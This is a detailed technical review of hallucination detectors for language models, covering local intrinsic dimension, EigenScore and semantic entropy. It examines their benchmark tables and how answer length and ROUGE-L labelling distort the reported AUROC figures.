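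Both versions use 500 neighbours. LID-GeoMLE needs a range of neighbourhood sizes, but the paper doesn't give the smallest one. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose it, and the choice affects the extrapolation.

An answer's nearest neighbour in the full collection is the answer itself, at a distance of zero. If the program doesn't exclude it, one of the log ratios is infinite and the LID is zero for every answer. Exact duplicates elsewhere in the data cause the same problem, but they are rarer here than among EigenScore's ten samples, because two questions with the same answer still give different hidden states.

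### Choosing the layer

EigenScore uses the middle layer whatever the model or the data. LID's layer depends on the data. The program calculates every answer's LID at every layer and adds up the values for each layer. It then moves one layer beyond the layer with the highest total:

chosen layer = (layer with the largest sum of LIDs) + 1

Yin and colleagues arrived at this rule by plotting the total LID and the AUROC at each layer of Llama-2-7B for each dataset. Both curves rose and then fell, with the AUROC curve lagging by one or two layers. They suggest that the model first collects the information it needs and then takes another layer or so to turn it into a signal of truthfulness, but they did not test this.

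The rule uses only the LIDs, so applying it takes no labels, but finding it required AUROC curves, which are computed from labeled answers. The plots cover the same four datasets as the main results, so the 7B figures partly test the rule on the data that suggested it. Llama-2-13B, a larger model in the same family, provides a somewhat better test, though on the same datasets. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) later applied the rule to newer models in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, and the results were often close to chance.

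### What the reference set contains

The reference set is the collection in which the program looks for neighbours. It could contain only answers known to be right, which would require labels. A high LID might then mean that an answer doesn't fit in with the correct ones. The set could also contain reference answers written by people.

In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues draw an answer's neighbours from the model's own answers to the other questions in the dataset, with right and wrong ones mixed together. They define the dataset as the questions whose answers they want to check, "before knowing the ground truth". Neither the formula for local intrinsic dimension (LID) nor the rule for choosing the layer uses correctness labels. Only a separate analysis, which tracks how LID changes from token to token, uses a reference set of correct answers.

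In the tests with Llama-2-7B, about two thirds of the reference answers were right on TriviaQA but only about a quarter were right on HotpotQA, so a right answer's neighbours on HotpotQA are probably mostly wrong answers. If LID worked by measuring how well an answer fits in among true ones, its score there should be much lower. LID did score lowest on HotpotQA with the 7B model, but the gap was modest, and most of the other methods did poorly there too.

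Because the neighbours are other answers, an answer's LID may change when a user adds or removes other questions, whereas its EigenScore depends only on the samples for one question. However, LID scores the particular answer the user received, so it can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which EigenScore cannot do.

### The results in 2024

Yin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, with 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA require the model to answer from memory, while CoQA and the English part of TydiQA-GP supply a passage to read. For the entropy methods, the model also produced ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives AUROC with zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples.

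| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | TydiQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.725 | 0.621 | 0.678 | 0.631 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.694 |
| P(True) | 0.638 | 0.608 | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.540 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.666 | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.614 |
| LID-MLE | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.737 |
| LID-GeoMLE | **0.767** | **0.738** | **0.771** | **0.708** | **0.746** |

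| Llama-2-13B | CoQA | TydiQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.753 | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.758 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| P(True) | 0.649 | 0.624 | 0.511 | 0.518 | 0.576 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.645 | 0.597 | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.618 |
| LID-MLE | 0.763 | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| LID-GeoMLE | **0.772** | **0.759** | **0.775** | **0.749** | **0.764** |

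LID-GeoMLE comes first in every column. Predictive entropy, which lacks the correction for length, did about as well as length-normalised entropy overall, and was the best of the other methods for the 13B model on TriviaQA (0.751) and HotpotQA (0.738). The correction for curvature and density adds only 0.009 to the average for the 7B model and 0.013 for the 13B model, so most of the result comes from the simple 2004 formula. The lead over the other methods also held when Yin and colleagues marked a subset of the answers using a looser ROUGE-L cut-off or entailment.

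The lead is clearer for the smaller model. With Llama-2-7B, LID-GeoMLE is ahead of the best other method by 0.033 to 0.053 on each dataset. With Llama-2-13B, the margin is between 0.011 and 0.024. An AUROC from 2,000 questions with error rates like these has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the margins for the larger model aren't far outside the noise on any single dataset. That all four point the same way is better evidence than any one of them. (The paper puts the advantage on TriviaQA at 8%. This is a relative figure, and the actual difference for the 7B model is 0.053.)

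The comparison with the trained probe, SAPLMA, may understate how well probes can work. SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers but averaged only 0.614, below all the entropy methods. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained reached 0.81 even on self-consistent errors, which are the hardest kind. The two studies used different models and ways of marking answers, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap of this size suggests that SAPLMA was a weak probe here. Yin and colleagues conclude that LID still works where directions of truthfulness in the hidden states are hard to find, but it would be safer to conclude only that LID outperformed one probe trained in one way.

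EigenScore isn't among the methods in this comparison, so the original papers can't tell us which of the two scores is better.

### Five-shot prompts

On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, Yin and colleagues also used five-shot prompts, which show the model five example questions with answers before the real question. Most of LID's advantage disappeared with these prompts.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, zero-shot | Semantic entropy, five-shot | LID-GeoMLE, zero-shot | LID-GeoMLE, five-shot |
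|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.791 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 0.736 | 0.786 | 0.775 | 0.793 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.749 | 0.769 |

The examples raised semantic entropy's score by 0.050 to 0.073 and LID-GeoMLE's by only about 0.02. LID-GeoMLE still scored higher on TriviaQA, but by 0.01 or less. On HotpotQA, the two methods scored the same with the 7B model, and semantic entropy scored 0.012 higher with the 13B model.

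LID's performance does depend less on the prompt, which Yin and colleagues present as a strength, but the same figures also suggest that zero-shot prompts hurt semantic entropy's performance. The base Llama-2 model was not trained to follow instructions, so without examples to copy, it may answer one question with a name and the next with a rambling paragraph. This adds variation among the samples that is unrelated to uncertainty. Anyone using such a model in practice would probably include examples. In that case, LID roughly matched semantic entropy with one generation instead of ten, which is still a useful result.

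### Neighbours from another dataset

The main experiments take the neighbours from the same dataset as the answer, which may be impossible in practice. A user with one question about medieval history won't have 2,000 similar ones. Yin and colleagues therefore also tested neighbours from a different dataset. When the datasets match, the scores are the same as those of LID-MLE with Llama-2-13B in the main results, so the test appears to use that model and the uncorrected formula.

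| Answers tested | Neighbours from TriviaQA | Neighbours from HotpotQA | Neighbours from TydiQA | Neighbours from CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.747 |
| HotpotQA | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| TydiQA | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.751 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.763 |

Using neighbours from another dataset lowered AUROC in nine of the twelve combinations and raised it in the other three. AUROC fell by 0.011 on average, and the largest change was a drop of 0.039, for CoQA answers with HotpotQA neighbours. This is encouraging for practical use, because the performance of the trained probes that Tan and colleagues tested fell more when the questions changed.

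Yin and colleagues observe that the gains seem to occur when the neighbours come from a dataset the model is better at. Two of the three gains fit this pattern. CoQA neighbours improved the results on HotpotQA and TydiQA, and the 13B model answered 62% of CoQA questions correctly, compared with 33% for HotpotQA and 50% for TydiQA. HotpotQA, where the model was wrong most often, supplied the worst neighbours for each of the other datasets, which also fits. But the largest gain, from 0.748 to 0.765 on TriviaQA, came from TydiQA neighbours, even though the model did better on TriviaQA, where it answered 72% of the questions correctly.

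The result is also a little odd for a local measure. CoQA prompts contain a whole passage and TriviaQA prompts a single question, so the two datasets' hidden states may well lie in different regions. If they do, an answer's 500 neighbours from the other dataset are all far away, and their distances can't describe the dimension of the data near the answer. The score still detected errors, at 0.745 for CoQA answers with TriviaQA neighbours.

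### What the method needs

LID needs only one generation per question, which is its main practical advantage over EigenScore and semantic entropy. It therefore has no sampling temperature or number of samples to set, and it can score an existing answer if the model can process the text again to recover the hidden state.

Before estimating the local intrinsic dimension of a first answer, the user has to run the same model on many other questions and save the hidden states. To choose a layer, the program needs the last token's state at every layer. For 2,000 answers from a 32-layer model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, that is about 262 million numbers, or roughly half a gigabyte at two bytes each. After that, it needs only the chosen layer's states, which take up about 16 megabytes. Measuring the distances from a new answer to the 2,000 saved ones takes about eight million multiplications,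 while a model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion to generate one token. GeoMLE takes longer because it repeats the calculation on many resampled datasets, but it still generates no extra text.

A cut-off for flagging answers would probably have to change with the type of question. In the published GeoMLE estimates, the hidden states of right answers on TriviaQA had an average dimension of 8.7, compared with 12.0 for wrong answers. On CoQA, the averages were 14.0 for right answers and 16.1 for wrong ones. Wrong answers have the higher average within each dataset, but right answers on CoQA have a higher dimension on average than wrong answers on TriviaQA. A cut-off of 10 or 11 might work reasonably well for trivia, but it would probably flag most of the right answers to CoQA's questions about passages.

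## What local intrinsic dimension measures in a language model

Yin and colleagues hypothesize that wrong answers have higher local intrinsic dimension (LID) because they mix two distributions, human text and text the model invented. In their account, human writing is structured, so its hidden states vary in few directions, and true answers resemble it. When the model follows a human-written prompt with an invented answer, the mixture varies in more directions than human text does.

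### The mixing hypothesis

The hypothesis requires the model's right answers to resemble human writing and its wrong answers to depart from it. In a detection test, the model writes both kinds of answer after a human-written prompt, so if mixing human and model text were enough to raise LID, it would raise it for both. Such a difference between right and wrong answers is possible, but not obvious. For example, "James Coburn" correctly names the actor who played the title role in the Flint films, but the wrong answer "John Cusack" is equally ordinary English.

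Mixing should raise LID only if it places an answer's hidden state away from the surfaces where the other answers lie. If the hidden state lies where two flat sheets of points cross, its neighbours come from both sheets, but the number on each sheet grows as the square of the radius. The total does too, so the LID is still 2. If the hidden state instead lies above a single sheet, at a height of half the distance to its farthest neighbour, the Levina–Bickel formula gives about 3.7 when the sheet has many evenly spread points. At a height of nine tenths of that distance, it gives about 20. The sheet is still two-dimensional, but the hidden state has no close neighbours, so its distances to them are all similar, and the formula gives a high dimension when distances are similar.

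### LID along the answer

To test the hypothesis, Yin and colleagues tracked LID token by token in answers to TriviaQA questions. They compared the model's wrong answers with the reference answers to the same questions, estimating LID from neighbours in another set of complete, correct answers. The reference answers had a lower LID at every stage, and only their LID dropped sharply near the end.

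This result fits the hypothesis, but people wrote the reference answers and the model wrote the wrong ones, so the two groups differ in authorship as well as truth. The comparison leaves out correct answers written by the model, which a detector has to tell apart from the model's errors.

Yin and colleagues also made mixed answers by giving the model the first half of a reference answer and letting it write the rest. For the five cases they published, the table shows the LID at the last token, which is the value the detector uses.

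| Question (shortened) | Reference answer | Model's answer | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star of the Flint films | James Coburn, 4.79 | John Cusack, 5.05 | James Garner, 6.98 |
| Manager of both Aston Villa and Celtic | Dr Josef Venglos, 5.74 | 1970s Celtic manager Jock Stein, 6.87 | Dr Josef Smeda, 7.46 |
| Vehicle with the number plate SCV 1 | The Popemobile, 6.72 | 007's Aston Martin DB5, 6.70 | The Black Pearl, 7.86 |
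| Butler in a J. M. Barrie play | The Admirable Crichton, 5.41 | Jeeves, 6.43 | The Admirable Bertiel, 7.29 |
| Whitcomb Judson's invention | Zip fastener, 6.47 | The sewing machine, 7.49 | Zip per1, 9.05 |

The mixed answer has the highest LID in all five cases, as the hypothesis predicts, and the reference answer has the lowest in four. In the number plate case, the correct answer has an LID of 6.72 and the model's wrong answer 6.70, so LID could not separate them, even though a human wrote the correct one, which should have made the difference easier to detect.

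The pattern also depends on using the last token. The paper prints the LID of every token, and if we average these values over each answer, the mixed answer has the highest average only in the Aston Villa case. It has the lowest in the Flint and Barrie cases. If mixing two distributions raised LID throughout the model's half of the answer, the averages should show the effect more clearly.

Some of the mixed answers also end in strange fragments, such as "Bertiel" and "per1", which the model produced when it had to continue a phrase in capital letters. Few other answers end like that, so the hidden states of these answers may have a high LID because they are unusual, whether or not two distributions are involved.

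### Human text and machine text

The premise that human text has a lower dimension than a model's text seems to conflict with a well-tested result. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov et al., 2023) found that human text had the higher dimension, between 9 and 10 for most English passages, compared with about 8 for machine-written ones. The difference was large enough to use for detecting machine-written text.

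They took passages of about 300 tokens, used a separate model, RoBERTa, to turn each token into a vector, and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of points. Their preferred estimator joins the points with the shortest possible network of lines and measures how fast its length grows as points are added. On a flat sheet, four times as many points make the network about twice as long, and in higher dimensions it grows faster. A detector based on the Levina–Bickel formula worked about as well, so the choice of estimator doesn't explain the conflict.

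The explanation is that the two studies measure different point clouds. Tulchinskii and colleagues use the tokens within one text as points, while Yin and colleagues use the final token of each of many answers. Neither dimension determines the other. In a thousand copies of one richly varied essay, the tokens within each copy spread in many directions, but the final tokens coincide. In a thousand texts that each repeat a different word, the tokens within each text barely vary, but the final tokens could differ in many ways. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes more generally that an image gives one point per layer but a prompt gives one for every token, so researchers studying language models first have to decide which points' dimension to estimate.

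Both findings can therefore be true. But the mixing hypothesis can't be based on a general rule that human text is geometrically simpler, because within a single text, human writing had a higher dimension than the output of the models tested in 2023. That result also depends on how the model generates its text. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that text sampled at a high temperature had a higher dimension on average than human text. Random tokens had the highest dimension of all, and a single repeated token had the lowest.

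*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap in dimension between human and machine text has shrunk for newer models. In the paper's own tests, genre made a large difference, with scientific prose at about 8, encyclopedic text at about 9, and fiction and opinion at about 10.5. Texts with a more varied vocabulary scored higher, and texts whose sentences repeated each other's words scored lower. Strengthening features for emotion or personal narrative inside a model raised the dimension of the text it wrote, while strengthening features for formal, scientific writing lowered it. None of these properties is a measure of truth, so a fabricated abstract could easily have a lower dimension than an honest diary entry.

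The dimension of a single text would be unreliable for short answers in any case. Pedashenko and colleagues left out texts of fewer than 150 tokens because the estimates became unstable, and a typical trivia answer has fewer than ten. *D-Score* (2026) still looks for hallucinations within one text, by estimating how many directions the hidden states of its tokens occupy. It proposes that when a claim conflicts with the model's internal knowledge, the hidden states may contain weak signals of uncertainty alongside the claim itself. It defines hallucination as an unsupported claim to which the model assigns low internal belief, so it excludes errors that the model treats as true.

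### How local the measure is

LID is supposed to describe the immediate surroundings of a point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, advise using enough neighbours for a stable estimate but not so many that they stop being local. Yin and colleagues give a similar warning, but in their tests detection kept improving as they added neighbours and was best when the neighbours made up nearly the whole dataset. About 200 neighbours were enough to match the best entropy method. The estimated dimension fell as the number of neighbours rose, with values ranging from about 30 down to 6.

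Suppose the neighbours are all the other answers in the dataset. The formula then becomes

1/LID = log(distance to the farthest answer) − average log distance to the rest

and nothing in it is local any more. An answer in the thick of the cloud has some neighbours very close and others far away, so the right-hand side is large and LID is low. For an answer far from all the others, the distances are nearly equal and LID is high, just as for the point hovering above the sheet.

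This suggests that the score partly reflects how unusual an answer is among all the answers. Yin and colleagues did not test this inference, which rests on the formula and the trend. They could have tested it by comparing LID with a simple distance measure, such as how far each hidden state lies from the average one. If correct, the inference would also help explain why neighbours from an unrelated dataset worked nearly as well as neighbours from the same one.

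More neighbours also make the estimate less noisy, which could explain some of the improvement, but probably not much of it beyond 500 neighbours. With 500, the noise should already be small compared with the difference in dimension between right and wrong answers on TriviaQA.

LID can also contain information that simpler measures, such as average distance, do not. Ma and colleagues constructed two points that each had 50 neighbours within the same radius, at the same average distance. A measure of density gave both points the same value, but their LIDs were 4.36 and 1.53. Nobody has shown how much of LID's success with answers comes from this additional information.

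If unusualness is a large part of the signal, LID should be good at detecting answers that are odd in form or content, but worse at detecting plausible mistakes. For example, a wrong name of the usual kind, in the usual format, may have a hidden state in a dense part of the cloud.

### The curve across layers

Average LID rises and then falls across the layers of Llama-2-7B, a hunchback shape that researchers had already found in image classifiers. Yin and colleagues suggest that it falls because the last layers condense the information gathered earlier into what the model needs to choose a word.

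The middle peak seems to result from training. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that the peak is much lower for random text and missing in untrained models. The peak also occurs at roughly the depth where hidden states become useful for tests of grammar and meaning. These findings support the interpretation that the model represents the most about a text's meaning at the peak.

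*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) measured intrinsic dimension on 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models had a second peak near the output. Wang and colleagues found that the later peak is often higher. They suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning, and that the later one appears because information about particular words returns as the model prepares to predict the next token.

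The original rule selects the layer after the one with the highest total LID. If the second, later peak is higher than the first, the rule selects a layer near the output, where LID may mostly reflect wording. Wang and colleagues therefore use the first substantial peak instead.

A peak in average LID doesn't by itself explain why wrong answers have a higher LID than right ones. The average covers both kinds of answer and could be high in a layer where the two have the same LID.

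### LID during training

Yin and colleagues also measured LID while training Llama-2-7B to follow written instructions. They used 756 tasks with 200 examples each and checked the model every 300 steps, up to step 3,000. Average LID tended to rise on both TriviaQA and TydiQA, and accuracy improved. On TriviaQA, LID and accuracy both reached local lows at steps 600 and 1,800. The researchers suggest that the model's representations became richer, and that LID could help developers choose which version of a model to keep.

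Within one model, a high LID is a sign of a wrong answer, but from one version of the model to the next, a higher average LID went with more right answers. Both findings could hold if, for example, right answers averaged 9 and wrong ones 12 before training, and 11 and 14 afterwards, with fewer wrong ones. LID would separate right from wrong equally well in both versions, but a cut-off of 10.5 that worked before training would flag most of the right answers afterwards. The average LIDs of two models also don't show which one hallucinates more.

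In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, however, Janapati and Ji (2024) found that intrinsic dimension mostly didn't follow accuracy. They trained two Llama models on eight datasets and used TwoNN to estimate one dimension for each whole set of prompts. The dimension sometimes fell early in training and then generally rose, and some large gains in accuracy came while it was falling.

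Janapati and Ji also compared fine-tuned models with untuned ones given worked examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned models were more accurate but had a lower dimension. Doimo and colleagues, however, had found in 2024 that fine-tuned models had the higher dimension. As examples were added to the prompt, the dimension tended to change until there were five to ten, then levelled off or fell. A LID cut-off chosen with one style of prompt may therefore not suit another, even for the same model and questions.

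*Less is More* (2025) concludes that a fall in average local dimension tends to come before an improvement in performance, which is nearly the opposite of what Yin and colleagues concluded. When RoBERTa was trained on a set of dialogues, the local dimension fell clearly on new dialogues of the same kind but hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit text. In another experiment, small models were trained on addition modulo 197, where sums start again from zero at 197. Some only memorised their training examples, while others eventually learned to solve new sums. In the models that learned, the dimension dropped at about the time accuracy on new sums began to rise.

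The point clouds are again different. *Less is More* uses tokens from anywhere in a dataset, usually at the last layer, while Yin and colleagues look at answers one at a time. A model could learn to represent the tokens of a familiar kind of text more compactly while its answers to varied questions become more distinct.

Different kinds of training change a model's representations differently. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that training on example responses expands them, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards compresses them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that tuning concentrates the part of the hidden state used for prediction, without expanding it. These studies measure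 properties other than LID, but they make it unlikely that instruction tuning always raises LID as it did in Llama-2-7B.

### LID and adversarial images

Using LID to detect errors comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high LID, for reasons close to the mixing hypothesis. Normal images lie on low-dimensional surfaces. An attack can change any pixel, so it usually pushes the image slightly off its surface, where its neighbours come from more than one surface. This version of the argument requires the point to lie off the surface.

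Their detector measured an image's LID at every layer of the classifier, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a batch of 100 normal images. A second, small classifier then learned from labelled examples which LIDs indicated an attack. Against the strongest attack they tried, the detector had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.992 on three sets of images. They also tried an attack designed to keep LID low, which failed at least 95.7% of the time.

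Other researchers found weaknesses within months. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that the detector misses high-confidence adversarial images, even when the attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) measured the effect by varying a setting that controls how confident the classifier must be in its wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the detector caught 89% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack at the lowest setting and 40% at the highest. AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.829, even though the detector had trained on the same attack at the same setting each time.

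The detector did worse when trained on a mixture of all the confidence settings, catching less than 45% of the images from each attack. It also did badly when the attacker used a different network to make the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 31% of the high-confidence images from one such attack, while 98% of them fooled the classifier.

These failures matter more for security than for detecting a language model's ordinary errors on trivia questions, where no one is repeatedly trying to lower the LID to evade the detector. An AUROC of 0.829 is also higher than any that Yin and colleagues report for answers. But the detector lost most of its power where the classifier was most confidently wrong. If language models behave the same way, LID will be weakest on the confident errors that EigenScore also misses. *GradID* (2025) still describes the higher LID of adversarial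 images as a consistent finding, but its detector measures the dimension of a network's gradients instead of its activations.

### LID and malformed images

In image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, a high LID again signals an error. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) examines structural hallucinations, such as hands with six fingers. The researchers generated 128 pictures of hands and asked people to mark the malformed ones. The malformed hands had a higher LID, and LID separated them from the well-formed hands better than two other scores did.

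Their method makes the estimate without neighbours, by adding a little noise to a finished picture and using the model to predict that noise. The model can identify noise that makes the picture implausible, but not noise that turns it into another plausible picture. The prediction error therefore indicates how many directions the picture could vary in, according to the model. For a badly drawn hand, these may include nonsensical ones, such as a change in the number of fingers.

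One of the two weaker scores resembles EigenScore. It is the total variance of the pictures produced by making 32 slight changes to the starting noise. Sobieski and colleagues explain that this variance also rises when a picture can change in legitimate ways, such as when a normal hand could have many skin tones. Counting directions avoids part of that problem because it ignores how far the picture can change in each one.

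They also changed the image generation process to lower LID, a step that the research on language models did not take. Human judges found fewer malformed pictures than with the other correction methods. This is better evidence than a correlation that LID is related to the cause of the errors. The result doesn't transfer directly to text, though, because this LID describes the pictures the model could have made instead of the one it made. This is closer to resampling an answer than to comparing it with answers to other questions.

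### Changes of scale

Multiplying every hidden state by ten would leave LID unchanged, but it would widen the gap between the EigenScores of the iron and Stanley Cup questions from 1.23 to about 2.4. The model's answers and the angles between their hidden states would not change.

LID stays the same only when every distance changes by the same factor. Moving one answer away from all the others changes the ratios between its distances to them and usually raises its LID.

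## How correctness labels and answer length affect the results

A detector's AUROC depends on which answers are marked correct, as well as on the detector's scores. EigenScore has an AUROC of 0.75 on five of LLaMA-7B's published answers (electors, Welch, the Red Wings, MacArthur and the Highway of Heroes). A sixth answer, "in the small intestine", responds to the iron question and has an EigenScore of −1.40. Chen and colleagues marked it wrong, which brings the AUROC to 6.5 out of 8, or 0.81. Marking it correct, on the grounds that the duodenum is part of the small intestine, would bring the AUROC to 5.5 out of 9, or 0.61, with the same scores.

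A single label matters much less among thousands of answers, but systematic marking errors don't average out. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish two cases. In the first, the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Their formula then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

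where p is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.71. Errors like these make every useful detector look worse, but on average they leave the detectors in the same order.

Marking errors can depend on something that also affects the detector's scores, such as answer length. If the detector gives long answers high hallucination scores and the marking rule wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, the rule's mistakes inflate the detector's AUROC.

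### How ROUGE-L penalises long answers

Chen and colleagues use the most common version of ROUGE-L, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the answer's words that belong to the sequence it has in common with the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that do. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If an answer of n words contains the whole of a reference of m words, the score is therefore

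ROUGE-L = 2m / (n + m)

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question asking when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference answer. The model's answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", has twelve words, so its ROUGE-L score is 2/13, or 0.15, and it is labelled a hallucination. With a cut-off of 0.5, ROUGE-L mislabels every correct answer that is more than three times as long as the reference. With a cut-off of 0.3, the answer can be up to about 5.7 times as long.

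ROUGE can also mark wrong answers as correct. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", although the only word that matters is wrong. But *The Illusion of Progress* describes rejecting long correct answers as ROUGE's most frequent error.

Scoring answers by recall alone would remove the penalty for length, since extra words don't lower recall. But Santilli and colleagues point out that a model could then get full marks by listing several wrong answers along with the right one.

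### Comparing the labels with human judgment

For *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues had three people mark each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to NQ-Open, a short-answer version of Natural Questions. The LLM judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. These figures appear to be Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because they and the published precision and recall all fit the following counts.

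| Marked by | Answers marked wrong | Of these, wrong according to people | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 3 |

ROUGE and the judge correctly labelled the same number of wrong answers, but ROUGE also labelled 100 of the 130 right answers as wrong, compared with 24 for the judge. Janiak and colleagues deliberately favoured answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably score above 0.142 on ordinary answers.

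Santilli and colleagues ran a check without that selection, drawing 450 questions at random from three question sets and having four people mark each of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Two model-based judges again agreed best with people, followed by a version of ROUGE-L recall that requires the answer to contain the whole reference. The two rules used in the main EigenScore experiments, the usual ROUGE-L score and sentence similarity with a cut-off of 0.9, both did poorly. However, the prompt asked for a complete sentence, which puts any rule that penalises length at a disadvantage.

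Both rules were also very sensitive to the cut-off, and the best value varied between question sets. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) handles this by fitting the cut-off to human labels separately for each model, then testing it on answers not used in the fitting.

### EigenScore with an LLM judge

Janiak and colleagues then tested detectors on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each question, the model produced ten samples at temperature 1 for the detectors and one answer at temperature 0.1 to be labelled correct or incorrect. They labelled this answer once with ROUGE-L, at a cut-off of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives EigenScore's AUROC under both sets of labels.

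| Model and prompt | Labels | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | ROUGE-L | 0.816 | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| Llama, zero-shot | LLM judge | 0.686 | 0.638 | 0.734 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | ROUGE-L | 0.873 | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | LLM judge | 0.669 | 0.648 | 0.652 |
| Llama, five-shot | ROUGE-L | 0.813 | 0.725 | 0.745 |
| Llama, five-shot | LLM judge | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.762 |
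| Mistral, five-shot | ROUGE-L | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.717 |
| Mistral, five-shot | LLM judge | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

EigenScore's AUROC drops most for Mistral on NQ-Open with zero-shot prompts, from 0.873 to 0.669. The paper gives this drop as 30.4%, but that figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 23%. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, it may be more informative that EigenScore's lead over guessing fell by more than half, from 0.373 to 0.169.

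Random marking errors can't explain this. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers to these questions as correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge. If the judge is right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE rejected were correct. If errors on that scale were unrelated to EigenScore, the formula above implies that its AUROC under ROUGE would have been about 0.61 or less. The measured value was 0.873, so the correct answers that ROUGE rejected must have tended to have high EigenScores.

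Changing the labels also reverses the ranking of EigenScore and semantic entropy. With zero-shot prompts and ROUGE labels, EigenScore's average over the three question sets was higher than semantic entropy's, by 0.012 for Llama and 0.035 for Mistral. With the judge's labels, it was lower by 0.074 and 0.056. Semantic entropy's average changed less than EigenScore's, rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral.

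The gap is much smaller with five-shot prompts. EigenScore's average drop shrinks from 0.077 to 0.014 for Llama and from 0.161 to 0.066 for Mistral. The examples in the prompt have answers such as "Paris" and "Seven", which encourage the model to answer in a word or two, so ROUGE marks fewer correct answers as wrong. Both kinds of prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, but without examples the models often gave longer ones.

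### Answer length as a detector

With ROUGE labels, the length of Mistral's zero-shot answers detected hallucinations on NQ-Open better than any of the dedicated detection methods, with an AUROC of 0.934. With the judge's labels, its AUROC was 0.634. Wrong answers tend to be longer, but ROUGE labels greatly exaggerate the difference.

Janiak and colleagues also measured how strongly each detector's scores correlate with answer length. EigenScore's correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so a linear fit on length alone accounts for about 68% and 80% of the variation in EigenScore. For semantic entropy, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63.

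They then compared the detectors with three simple measures of length. The AUROCs below are for five-shot prompts with the judge's labels, averaged over the three question sets.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

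Mean length came within 0.026 of EigenScore for Llama and beat it by 0.019 for Mistral. This weakens the case for EigenScore, which needs access to hidden states, while mean length can be computed from the text of the ten answers. For Mistral, even the length of a single answer did as well as EigenScore. Semantic entropy did better on average than every length measure.

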